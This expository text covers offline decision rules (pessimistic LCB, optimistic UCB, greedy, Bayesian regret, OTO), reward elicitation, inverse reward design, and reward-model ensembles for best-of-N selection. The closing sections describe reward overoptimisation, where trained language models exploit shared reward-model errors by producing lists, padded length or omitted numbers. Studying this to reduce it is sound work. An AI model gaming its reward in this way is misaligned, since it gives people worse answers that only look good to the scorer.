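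Under a uniform prior, an arm that succeeded on its only pull has an expected success rate of 2/3, so the expected-reward rule still makes the same choice as the greedy rule. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the arms' true success rates are distributed. If they really were spread evenly between 0 and 1, arms with this record would succeed 2/3 of the time on average, and LCB would be wrong to prefer the steady arm.

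A prior mean of 0.25 isn't enough by itself either. Beta(0.25, 0.75) has the same mean but puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, and one success raises its expected rate to 0.625. The record can't show which prior is better. Single pulls of many arms look the same whether every arm succeeds a quarter of the time or a quarter of the arms always succeed and the rest never do. An arm that succeeded on its one pull has a success rate of 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second. A second pull of each arm would distinguish the two cases, but the chooser can't make any more pulls.

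### The optimiser's curse

In the ten-arm example, each arm's average is an unbiased estimate of its true mean, but the highest average tends to overestimate the true mean of its arm. Across many such records, the arm that the greedy rule picks has an average of about 0.97 in the data and a true mean of about 0.26.

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, and is then disappointed. This is called the optimiser's curse. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites Smith and Winkler (2006) for the idea and lists avoiding the curse as one advantage of the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule.

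A choice can be disappointing without being wrong. If the ten arms were the only ones available, the greedy chooser would expect a reward of 1 and get 0.25, but no other arm would have been better. LCB would make the same choice, because subtracting the same penalty from every arm leaves their order unchanged. The curse leads to a worse choice in the original example because the arms' records differ so much in length. A single pull can easily overstate an arm's value by 0.75, while 490 pulls of the steady arm give an estimate with almost no error.

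An expected-reward chooser with an accurate prior avoids the curse, since the posterior mean already allows for lucky records. But if it uses a uniform prior when every arm actually succeeds a quarter of the time, it would expect 0.67 and get 0.25 on average. LCB's figure is usually too low. The promising arm's lower bound is 0.28, which is useful as a cautious minimum but is a poor forecast.

### What LCB guarantees

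LCB applies the maximin rule to an uncertainty set built from the data. For each arm, the set contains every mean reward that differs from the arm's observed average by no more than the arm's penalty, and the lower bound is the lowest of these. Unlike the fixed set in the treatment example, this set excludes values that the data make improbable, so a long enough run of successes can change LCB's choice.

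Its main guarantee takes one line to prove. If every true mean lies within its penalty of the average, then

$$\text{chosen arm's mean} \ \ge\ \text{its lower bound} \ \ge\ \text{best arm's lower bound} \ \ge\ \text{best arm's mean} - 2b(a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm. The regret is therefore at most twice the best arm's penalty, however short the other records are. In the ten-arm example this limit is about 0.19. For the promising arm it would be 1.23, which says nothing, because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

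The same argument works for any arm, so LCB does almost as well as every arm with a long record, even if none of them is the best. This is useful to a hospital that wants to be sure that a new policy won't be much worse than the treatment it has used for years.

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if each of the $N$ pulls in the record had probability at least $1/C$ of being a pull of the best arm, LCB's average regret is at most of order $\sqrt{C/N}$, up to logarithmic factors. When $C$ is 2 or more, no rule can guarantee a smaller order. The best arm received roughly $N/C$ pulls, so the guarantee improves only with more pulls of that arm.

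When the best arm accounts for more than half the pulls in the record, a much better rule is to pick the most-pulled arm and ignore the payouts. If whoever made the record chose the best arm two thirds of the time, 100 pulls are enough to bring this rule's average regret below 0.003. Its regret falls exponentially with $N$, while LCB's guarantee falls only like $1/\sqrt N$. The rule works by imitating someone who usually chose well, and it can fail completely when the best arm has less than half the pulls.

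A very large penalty makes LCB behave like the most-pulled rule, and a penalty of zero makes it the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting in between is the best possible for every kind of record. If the penalty is large enough to match the exponential rate when the best arm has two thirds of the pulls, it is too large when that arm has one sixth. To set the penalty correctly, the chooser would need to know which kind of record it has, which it can't learn from the record.

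This failure disappears in contextual bandits with at least two contexts, where LCB is optimal up to logarithms for every $C$. A rare context may be missing from the record, in which case imitation cannot reveal the best arm for it. With $S$ contexts, every rule therefore has a worst-case regret of at least order $S/N$, so no rule can achieve the exponential rate that LCB misses with a single context.

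### Three rules with almost the same worst case

Xiao and colleagues compare LCB with the greedy rule and with an optimistic rule, UCB, which *adds* an allowance for uncertainty. They write all three as one formula, picking the arm with the highest value of

$$\text{average} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}},$$

where $\alpha$ is negative for LCB, zero for greedy and positive for UCB. Optimism seems pointless here, since there are no later pulls to benefit from exploring. Yet Xiao and colleagues prove that all three rules have worst-case regret within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, provided that $\alpha$ isn't too large in either direction.

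The worst case depends mainly on the arm with the shortest record. Suppose one arm is known to be worth 0.5, and another has a single, very noisy pull and could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Avoiding the second arm leads to large regret if it is worth 1, and choosing it leads to large regret if it is worth 0. One noisy pull hardly helps to tell these cases apart, and more pulls of the known arm don't help at all. The three rules make different mistakes, but their largest mistakes are about the same size.

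Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, explain why this result is consistent with the proof that LCB beats the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues include in the uncertainty set only problems where the best arm has at least a stated share of the record. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of pulls of each arm and allow any arm to be the best, including one that nobody tried. LCB's advantage depends on the assumption that whoever produced the record pulled the best arm reasonably often.

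### When each rule does well

The rules perform very differently on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues derive a limit on each one's regret, and the limits are small under these conditions:

| Rule | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| LCB | A long record for some good arm |
| UCB | Long records for all the arms worse than some good arm |
| Greedy | A long record for some good arm and for all the arms worse than it |

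The example with one steady arm and ten rarely tried arms meets LCB's condition. UCB would pick one of the rarely tried arms every time, with a regret of 0.25. In the other example, if the promising arm is better, the only worse arm has 490 pulls, so UCB does well and picks the promising arm.

A record meets UCB's condition but not LCB's only if people tested the bad arms thoroughly and neglected the good ones. Suppose that five of ten arms have very long records and the other five have one pull each, with every division equally likely. UCB's limit matches or beats LCB's in only one of the 252 possible divisions, the one where the five well-tested arms are the five worst. This compares limits on regret, which may be loose, rather than the regrets themselves. It is also an average-case argument, with a prior over which arms people tested, used because worst-case analysis couldn't separate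 the rules.

The assumption of equal chances could be wrong in either direction. Doctors tend to use treatments they believe in, so LCB should usually do better on a record of their choices, but UCB does better if the record was made before anyone invented the best treatment.

Simulations with 100 arms supported the table. The arms' mean payouts were spaced 0.01 apart, with the best at 1, and each arm's payouts had a standard deviation of 1. Xiao and colleagues made four kinds of record, with total sizes from ten to 100,000 pulls, and ran each rule 500 times.

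| Which arms the record singles out | Share of the pulls | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|
| The best arm | 30% | LCB |
| The tenth-best arm | 30% | LCB |
| The best arm | 0.01% | UCB |
| Each of the ten best arms | 0.01% | UCB |

The remaining arms shared the other pulls equally. In the largest record of the first kind, the best arm had 30,000 pulls and every other arm had about 700. In the largest record of the third kind, the best arm had ten pulls and the others had about 1,000 each. Xiao and colleagues designed these records to suit one rule or the other, so the simulations show that both situations exist but not how common they are.

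Another simulation partly addressed that question. It varied the number of arms from 2 to 20, gave 100 pulls to a random half or quarter of them and one pull to each of the others, and counted how often each rule did best. LCB's share of wins quickly approached 100% as the number of arms grew. With only two arms, LCB and UCB each did better on half of the problems.

### No rule is best on every problem

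With fresh pulls, some algorithms can come close to the best achievable long-run regret on every fixed set of arms. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can do anything similar with a fixed record. For any rule, there is some problem on which another rule with a comparable worst case has a regret smaller by an arbitrarily large factor.

The proof uses two mirror-image problems, with arm 1 better in one and arm 2 better in the other. The greedy rule balances regret across the two problems as well as any rule can. But a rule that favours arm 1 has lower regret on the problem where arm 1 is better, and the ratio of the greedy rule's regret to that rule's regret there grows without limit as the record grows.

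That ratio can be misleading. With 100 pulls of each arm, a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by 1, the greedy rule's regret is less than one trillionth. A rule that favours arm 1 by 0.1 has a regret about 200 times smaller when arm 1 is better, but the difference is too small to matter in practice. The theorem's proof rules out one definition of a best rule by comparing regrets that are both close to zero. The simulations and the ten-arm example are better evidence that the choice of rule matters in practice.

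### Weighting problems by their difficulty

Neither the worst case nor a problem-by-problem comparison shows which rule is best, so Xiao and colleagues propose a weighted worst case. For each problem, they divide a rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when that arm is known, then take the largest ratio over all problems. The difficulty is of order $1/\sqrt{n_*}$, where $n_*$ is the number of pulls of the best arm.

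LCB's ratio never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\log N}$, but the ratios of the greedy rule and UCB have no such limit. Xiao and colleagues show this with an example in which the arms' means differ by 0.1, the worse arm has been pulled once, and the better arm's record grows. The greedy rule's regret never falls below 0.046, nor UCB's below 0.05, while the difficulty shrinks towards zero. After a million pulls of the better arm, the greedy rule's regret is at least about 46 times $1/\sqrt{n_*}$.

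This criterion favours LCB because it discounts the mistakes LCB makes. If the promising arm succeeds 90% of the time, LCB's regret for rejecting it is 0.4. But that arm has only ten pulls, so $1/\sqrt{n_*}$ is about 0.32 and the ratio is 1.3. A criterion that weighted problems by how well the record covers the *worse* arms would presumably discount UCB's mistakes in the same way. Xiao and colleagues claim only that the result characterises pessimism, which helps when the record contains enough information to predict the best arm's value.

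### A Bayesian objection to LCB

If the chooser has a posterior, the arm with the highest posterior mean minimises average regret, so LCB's penalty for uncertainty can only move the choice away from that arm. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that LCB is also a poor choice for the more cautious aim of minimising a high quantile of regret under the posterior. They use "Bayesian regret" to mean this quantile instead of the average. At 90% confidence, it is the level that regret has at most a 10% chance of exceeding, which we can call the 90% regret.

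In an invented example with two arms, one arm is worth exactly 0, and the other's value has a normal posterior with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The uncertain arm has about a 2% chance of being worse than the other. Any LCB rule that subtracts more than two standard deviations still picks the arm worth 0. That choice has a 90% regret of 0.33, because the uncertain arm has about a 10% chance of being worth at least that much. Picking the uncertain arm has a 90% regret of 0.

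Petrik and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a given penalty, they build a problem in which LCB prefers a safe arm to several uncertain ones with higher posterior means. Avoiding the uncertain arms can cause high regret because they can turn out very well. If the penalty is large enough, LCB has higher regret than picking the arm with the highest posterior mean, and making the uncertain arms more uncertain can make the difference arbitrarily large.

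The distinction between reward and regret in the three-arm table applies here to quantiles. Petrik and colleagues accept that LCB suits someone who wants a high-confidence minimum *reward*. With a normal posterior, picking a single arm to maximise that minimum is an LCB rule, but the penalty for uncertainty should match the confidence level. At 90% confidence, the uncertain arm's minimum is 0.07, which still beats the safe arm, worth 0. The safe arm has the better minimum only above about 97.7% confidence.

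Their own method, BRMOB, minimises an upper limit on the quantile of regret and can randomise. For any mix of arms, the shortfall against each single arm has a normal distribution with a mean $m_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$. If $\delta$ is the allowed chance of exceeding the limit and $K$ is the number of arms, one version of the limit is

$$\max_a \left( m_a + s_a\sqrt{2\log(K/\delta)} \right).$$

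Another version of the limit depends on the number of features that describe the arms, and BRMOB uses whichever version is tighter. Finding the mix with the lowest limit is a standard convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve quickly. Further steps can tighten the limit by dividing $\delta$ unequally among the arms.

Mixing arms can considerably reduce the regret quantile. Suppose the earlier example has ten independent arms like the uncertain one. The 90% quantile of regret is then about 0.43 for the safe arm, about 0.30 for any single uncertain arm, and about 0.22 for an equal mix of the ten. The figure for the mix is based on its *average* reward, as when a service spreads its users across the arms. If a single arm is drawn from the mix instead, the 90% quantile of its regret is still 0.30.

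Petrik and colleagues compared BRMOB with three other methods on simulated problems with between 5 and 100 arms. "Greedy", their name for the expected-reward rule, picked the arm with the highest posterior mean. A second method drew 4,000 samples from the posterior and picked the single arm with the lowest estimated quantile of regret. The third was FlatOPO, an LCB rule that Hong and colleagues published in 2023. BRMOB had the lowest regret throughout, especially when the posterior was very uncertain, though problems with many more arms than features were challenging for it. The sampling method was also designed to keep regret low but couldn't randomise between arms, so part of BRMOB's advantage probably comes from randomising.

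FlatOPO did worse than picking the arm with the highest posterior mean. It is an extremely cautious form of LCB. With 50 independent arms at 90% confidence, its formula subtracts 24 posterior standard deviations from each arm's posterior mean. Petrik and colleagues also tried other penalties, but FlatOPO did not do better than the posterior-mean rule with any of them.

These tests measured regret under the same posterior that the methods used to choose. They show that LCB is a poor way to lower regret when the posterior is right. They don't cover cases where the prior is wrong, and the possibility of a wrong prior is the main reason to use a rule that doesn't use a prior.

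### When fresh pulls become available

A learner with a record of past pulls can often make new ones too. For example, a company with years of logs from its old system may start testing new systems. Sentenac and colleagues study how such a company should combine its record with the new pulls.

Regret can be measured against the best arm or against the average reward from continuing to pull the arms in their recorded proportions. UCB does badly on the second measure in short runs, because it tries the arms with the fewest recorded pulls even when good, familiar ones are available. LCB does badly against the best arm in long runs, because it may never try that arm. When the record covers all the arms equally, UCB's guarantees are at least as good as LCB's on both measures for every length of run.

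One simulation had 20 arms and a record of 2,000 pulls, with 200 for each of the first ten arms and none for the rest. The recorded arms succeeded half the time. In one version, all the unrecorded arms succeeded a quarter of the time, and LCB did better than UCB over both 200 and 2,000 new pulls. In the other version, one unrecorded arm succeeded three quarters of the time. LCB kept choosing recorded arms, so it fell short of the best arm by 0.25 successes per pull, or about 50 over 200 pulls and 500 over 2,000. It still did better than UCB over 200 pulls, which were too few for UCB to benefit from exploring, but did much worse over 2,000.

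Their algorithm, called OTO, decides before each pull whether it can afford to explore. It starts from the highest lower bound in the original record, $L_0$, which is the reward LCB can count on. When the number of new pulls $T$ is known, their budget formula simplifies to

$$\text{budget} = \alpha\beta T - \sum_{\text{optimistic pulls}} \left( L_0 - \text{arm's current lower bound} \right).$$

The sum includes the optimistic pull that OTO is considering. If the budget is positive, OTO makes that pull, and otherwise it follows LCB. $\beta$ reflects the uncertainty in the record's own average reward. The user chooses $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the $\alpha$ that separates LCB from UCB. OTO is the same as LCB at $\alpha = 0$ and behaves like UCB when $\alpha$ is large.

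In the simulation with $\alpha = 0.2$, the allowance $\alpha\beta T$ is about 15 for the short run and 171 for the long one, so OTO can explore much more in the long run. An arm that turns out well restores the budget OTO used to test it, because every optimistic pull of the arm adds to the budget once its lower bound rises above $L_0$.

When the length of the run is given, OTO explores at the start, when there is the most time left to use the results, and switches to LCB if the budget runs out. This happened in three of the four cases. In the fourth, a long run with a good unrecorded arm, the budget never ran out and OTO kept following UCB. When the length isn't given, OTO starts with an estimate and doubles it whenever the run outlasts it, which produces a burst of exploration each time. This added some regret in the case where UCB was best.

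Sentenac and colleagues prove that when the length is known, OTO's regret against the record is at most about $(1+\alpha)$ times LCB's guarantee. Against the best arm, OTO's guarantee is close to UCB's plus a term proportional to $1/(\alpha\beta)$. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore protects the old system better but increases the regret from discovering a new one, similar to the trade-off Lattimore found for a company protecting its existing strategy. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 worked best in their experiments.

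Sentenac and colleagues also tested the algorithm on data from Avazu, a mobile advertising company. They trained a model on a random sample of adverts, had it repeatedly choose one advert from ten, and made a new data set from its choices and the resulting clicks. They then trained six more models on that set and compared all seven on a held-out part of it. Model 3 had the smallest prediction error, 0.566, and the original model had the largest, 0.666. On a random sample of adverts the order reversed, with errors of 0.640 for model 3 and 0.394 for the original.

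Picking model 3 is a greedy choice that fails for a different reason from the lucky pull. The held-out set had about 3,000 entries, but they were all adverts that the original model had rated highly, so they were a poor guide to how the models would rank ordinary adverts. A penalty for short records wouldn't correct this, because a longer record collected the same way would be just as unrepresentative.

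Sentenac and colleagues then treated each model as an arm, with past pulls recorded only for the original model. When one of the new models was better than the original, LCB earned more than UCB over 3,000 pulls but less over 300,000. When all the new models were worse, LCB earned more than UCB over both numbers of pulls. OTO with $\alpha$ at 0.3 or 1 came close to the better of the two each time, and all three algorithms earned more than the model that had looked best on the held-out data.

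## Choosing when reward is inferred from human judgements

The numbers in a reward function often have to come from people, who find it hard to say exactly how much they want something. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the idea that a learner can observe its reward a "convenient fiction" outside a few special settings. They study problems in which each choice affects the next situation, so each arm is a whole plan. The user first gives only a lower and an upper limit for the reward of each action in each situation. The uncertainty set contains every reward function within those limits, and the computer narrows it by asking the user questions.

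### Letting regret choose the question

Regan and Boutilier, like Stoye, prefer minimax regret to maximin because it penalizes a plan for a low reward only if another plan would have earned more under the same reward function. The computer can also use the plan's maximum regret to decide when to stop asking for judgements, because no other plan could be better by more than that amount.

Each question is whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its current range, so either answer halves the range. Choosing which reward to ask about is harder. A simple method is to pick the one with the widest range. The "current solution" method uses the minimax-regret plan and the rival plan that would beat it by the most. It multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often one of these plans would collect that reward, and the next question is about the reward with the largest product.

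Here is an invented example with a single pull and no randomising:

| Arm | Lower limit | Upper limit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | −10 | 4 | 19 |

Under minimax regret, the chooser picks X, whose largest regret is 4 because Y could be worth that much more. Z has the widest range, but asking about it is useless because its highest possible value is below X's lowest. Under the current-solution method, the chooser asks whether Y is worth at least 6. If not, X's largest regret falls to 1. If so, the chooser switches to Y, with a largest regret of 2. Maximin also leads to X but involves no comparison with a rival, so under the corresponding method the chooser asks about X. The best choice then has a largest regret of 2.5 or 3.5, depending on the answer.

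Regan and Boutilier tested the methods on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. With minimax regret and current-solution questions, the computer had a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a near-optimal one after fewer than 50. After these questions, the reward ranges still had about 68% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range cut the total to about 16%, but regret fell more slowly. Most of the uncertainty therefore did not affect the choice. After the first few questions, the regret-based method even guaranteed a higher minimum reward than the maximin methods, because its questions were more informative.

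In a second test, the computer had to share resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations, compared with 68% for the maximin method's questions.

The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly. One wrong answer could remove the true reward function from the uncertainty set, and the guarantee would then fail. Regan and Boutilier left the problem of unreliable answers to later work.

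### A stated reward as evidence

Instead of answering questions, a designer may write down a whole reward function and leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes the function with only dirt and grass in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which her function doesn't penalise, and may drive through it if it follows the function literally.

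Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment she had in mind. Let $\tilde r$ be the written function, and let $V_R(\tilde r)$ be the average reward, according to $R$, of a robot that follows $\tilde r$ in that environment. Then

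$$P(\tilde r \mid R) \propto e^{\beta V_R(\tilde r)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more skilful designer. Bayes's rule turns this into a posterior over $R$. Since the original environment had no lava, functions that penalise lava, ignore it or reward it all explain the written function equally well.

The robot then draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and picks the path whose lowest reward over the sample is highest. This is the maximin rule with the sample as its uncertainty set.

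Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the path through the lava takes three steps and a detour takes seven. Three sampled reward functions add −10, 0 and 10 for crossing the lava, so the lava path is worth −13, −3 or 7, while the detour is always worth −7. An agent that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, which averages −3, while a maximin agent takes the detour. Averaging fails here because lava is equally likely to be good or bad in the sample. If the prior put lava's average value below −4, the agent maximising expected reward would take the detour too.

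Maximin can also be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better. The method also needs a candidate reward function close to the true one, and there might be none if, for instance, the robot described terrain only by its colour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates can include functions the designer could not have written.

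The method was tested on simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward function literally. It still avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for the terrain. Every method did worse when the written reward function relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

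### Choosing a common zero

Worst cases are comparable only if the reward functions share a zero, as the three-arm table showed when a constant was added to one function. The choice of zero can decide whether the robot enters the lava. If it scores paths relative to the detour, the detour gets 0 under every function and the lava path gets −6, 4 or 14, so maximin takes the detour. If it scores them relative to the lava path, the lava path gets 0 and the detour gets 6, −4 or −14, so maximin goes through the lava.

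Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore fix a reference point before comparing worst cases, and they tried three:

- **The starting position.** The robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The designer's environment.** The reference is what the written function would typically lead to there, so an uncertain robot tries to reproduce that behaviour.
- **The reward available.** The reference is a smoothed measure of how much reward the possible paths offer under each function.

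The designer's environment worked best as the reference point in their tests. They thought this was because the test maps were similar to the original map, and they expected the best reference point to vary between problems.

Subtracting the best available reward under each reward function brings maximin close to minimax regret, because only the shortfall from that best reward remains. This doesn't always make the robot safer. In the example, the largest regret is 6 for the lava path, when lava is bad, and 14 for the detour, when lava is good, so a robot using minimax regret goes through the lava.

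Another choice was whether to find the worst function for the whole path or separately for each step. Working step by step is more pessimistic, since it can combine the worst parts of several functions, but it was substantially more reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because each sampled function then has to capture the danger of only one kind of terrain.

### Three answers and three reward models

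The same choice between rules arises when a language model produces several answers to a prompt and a program has to pick one. The answers are the arms. Their scores come from a *reward model*, which developers train on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. If the model scores two answers $r_1$ and $r_2$, it predicts that a person will prefer the second with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)}}.$$

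Picking the highest-scoring of $N$ sampled answers is called *best-of-N* selection. A developer who doesn't trust a single reward model can train several, known as an *ensemble*, and treat them as the uncertainty set. Suppose three reward models score three answers like this:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 9, 9, 1 | 6.33 | 1 | 14.2 | 5 |
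| Even | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed | 7, 7, 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Maximizing the mean leads to the divisive answer, maximizing the minimum leads to the even one, and minimizing the maximum regret leads to the mixed one. Maximizing the mean minus a multiple of the variance also leads to the even answer if the multiple is above about 0.023.

The right choice depends on why the models disagree, which the scores alone don't show. If the model that gave the divisive answer a 1 misread it, that answer is probably the best. If that model noticed a false claim that the other two missed, the answer may be the worst.

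As in the three-arm table, counting the same reward function twice can change which option has the highest average. Suppose the two models that always agree are near copies of each other, and we count them as one. The mean is then 5 for the divisive answer, 5.5 for the mixed answer and 6 for the even answer, so choosing the highest mean selects the even answer.

The minimum again has the problem that the scores have no fixed zero. Only differences between scores affect the prediction, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt would fit the training data equally well. If the model that gave the 1 had 8 added to its scores, the minimum would switch to the divisive answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that these arbitrary constants make the minimum and the median meaningless. It corrects this by adding a small penalty in training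 that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. A score of zero then roughly means an average answer to that prompt, much as the inverse-reward-design robot used behaviour in the designer's environment as its reference.

### Experiments on the mean and the minimum

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and a variance-penalised mean of the rewards predicted by five small reward models. To measure the results without human raters, they treated the scores of a large reward model, with 7 billion parameters, as the true rewards. They used the large model to choose between pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained the five small models on the same preferences, varying only the random seed. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters.

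Coste and colleagues then selected from up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three rules beat the average result of using one small model, by up to about 30% with clean preferences and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy preferences, selecting by the mean eventually made the answers worse as the number of samples grew, but selecting by the minimum or the variance penalty didn't. They explain that one model that overrates an answer can raise the mean, whereas the minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it.

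Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from human raters and got a different ranking. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and turned each into five reward models, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Their main ensembles combined one reward model from each pretrained model. The program picked one of 64 summaries of a forum post, or one of 32 replies by an assistant. A larger reward model then compared each pick with an unselected answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the pick won.

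| Scoring rule | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Assistant replies, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean of five | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Minimum of five | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Using five models instead of one helped more than the choice of rule. The cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest models, and the mean did better with the largest. Some of the difference may be because Coste and colleagues sampled far more answers, which gave their programs many more chances to find one that a single model badly overrated.

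For summaries, an ensemble of the largest reward models also did better when its members came from different pretrained models. Choosing by mean score, it won 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% when its members came from the same pretrained model. Reward models with different pretraining agreed on the best of 16 summaries 40% of the time, compared with 57% for models with the same pretraining. Coste and colleagues' five models all came from one pretrained model, so they were the less varied kind.

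*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also argues for using the minimum of the reward models' estimates rather than their mean or a lower confidence bound. To reduce computation, its reward models share one network and differ only in their final layers. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that models that share this much are also likely to make the same mistakes.

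### Mistakes that every model makes

A fourth answer, added to the earlier three, is long, confident and wrong. All three reward models score it 10, although careful readers would give it 2. On the models' scores, it has the highest mean and the highest minimum, and its variance and largest regret are both zero, so every rule picks it.

The rules guard against disagreement among the reward models in the uncertainty set, but here the models agree. Armstrong's robot had the same problem when the true reward function was missing from its set. Adding more reward models helps only if at least one of the new models gives the answer a low score.

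Eisenstein and colleagues found shared mistakes like this when they trained language models to earn high scores from an ensemble of reward models. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the human comparisons, but about half of the model's replies after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The individual reward models rewarded the same habits as the ensemble, so replacing the mean with the minimum would probably have changed little.

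They suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for answers like those in the training data but underestimate it for very different ones, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A judge with different training can help expose this shared error. They also used a separate language model that had not seen the preference data, and it revealed more harm from training than the large reward model did.

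### Why more samples can make things worse

Sampling more answers makes it more likely that one of them is badly overrated. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are of the kind that scores 10 but is really worth 2. The rest are worth anything from 0 to 8, with equal probability, and get accurate scores. Best-of-N then performs as follows:

| Answers sampled | Chance of picking an overrated answer | Average true value of the pick |
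|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 6.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 2.0 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general account of this rise and fall. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. Let $C$ measure how much the language model's probabilities would have to change for it to answer as well as some better model. $C$ is large when the language model rarely gives the better model's answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N against the better model is at most

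$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

$C/N$ falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The other term grows because selecting from $N$ samples can make an answer up to $N$ times as likely as it was before. The average squared error on the chosen answer is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$, so its average error is at most $\sqrt{N}\varepsilon$.

With the best choice of $N$, this limit is of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less than order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and that on some problems best-of-N can't reach this order for any $N$. At $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$ is about 0.12 and $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is 0.04. Best-of-N reaches the lower order, up to logarithmic factors, if none of the better model's answers is extremely rare for the language model.

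### Caution about unusual answers

Huang and colleagues' own method needs only one reward model. It gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the language model's own probability of giving the answer and $\hat r(y)$ is its score. The program sets the threshold $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The user sets $\beta$, and a larger value makes the selection milder.

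For example, suppose three equally likely answers score 9, 7 and 4. At $\beta = 1$ the threshold is 6.5, and the method picks the top answer 83% of the time, the middle one 17% of the time, and never picks the lowest. At $\beta = 5$, it picks them 49%, 36% and 16% of the time.

The method is cautious because it can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of roughly the maximum score divided by $\beta$, however many answers the program samples. This protects against rare answers with mistaken scores, much as the LCB rule protects against arms with short records. In the example with 1% overrated answers, setting $\beta = 0.5$ raises their share of the picks to only about 9%, and the average true value stays near 6.6 once the sample is large enough. Best-of-10 does slightly better, at 6.8, but best-of-1,000 gets only 2.0. The method also does badly if $\beta$ is poorly chosen. At $\beta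 = 0.05$, about half the picks are overrated and the average falls to 4.8.

With a suitable $\beta$, the method's regret is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, the lowest order that any method can guarantee. Choosing that $\beta$ requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which the user may not know. For any fixed $\beta$, however, the guarantee still holds as the number of samples grows, unlike the guarantee for best-of-N.

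Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions. With the language model Phi-3-Mini, the weakest of four reward models and 8,192 sampled answers to each school mathematics problem, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. Across three sets of questions and four reward models, the cautious method had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons and was behind by less than one percentage point in the other four. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and they picked the best $\beta$ each time but kept $N$ at 8,192, which favours their method. They think best-of-N did well because each answer was either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that it should.

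Because this kind of caution doesn't rely on disagreement between reward models, it can reduce a mistake that they all make, but only if the overrated answers are rare. If 30% of the answers in the example were overrated, the method with $\beta = 0.5$ would always pick an overrated one.

Huang and colleagues' approach can also reject good answers because they are unusual, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises it as too conservative for this reason. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error indicates that an answer is unfamiliar, so the program subtracts a penalty from that answer's score before picking the answer with the highest score. An excellent answer unlike anything in the training data would still lose points.

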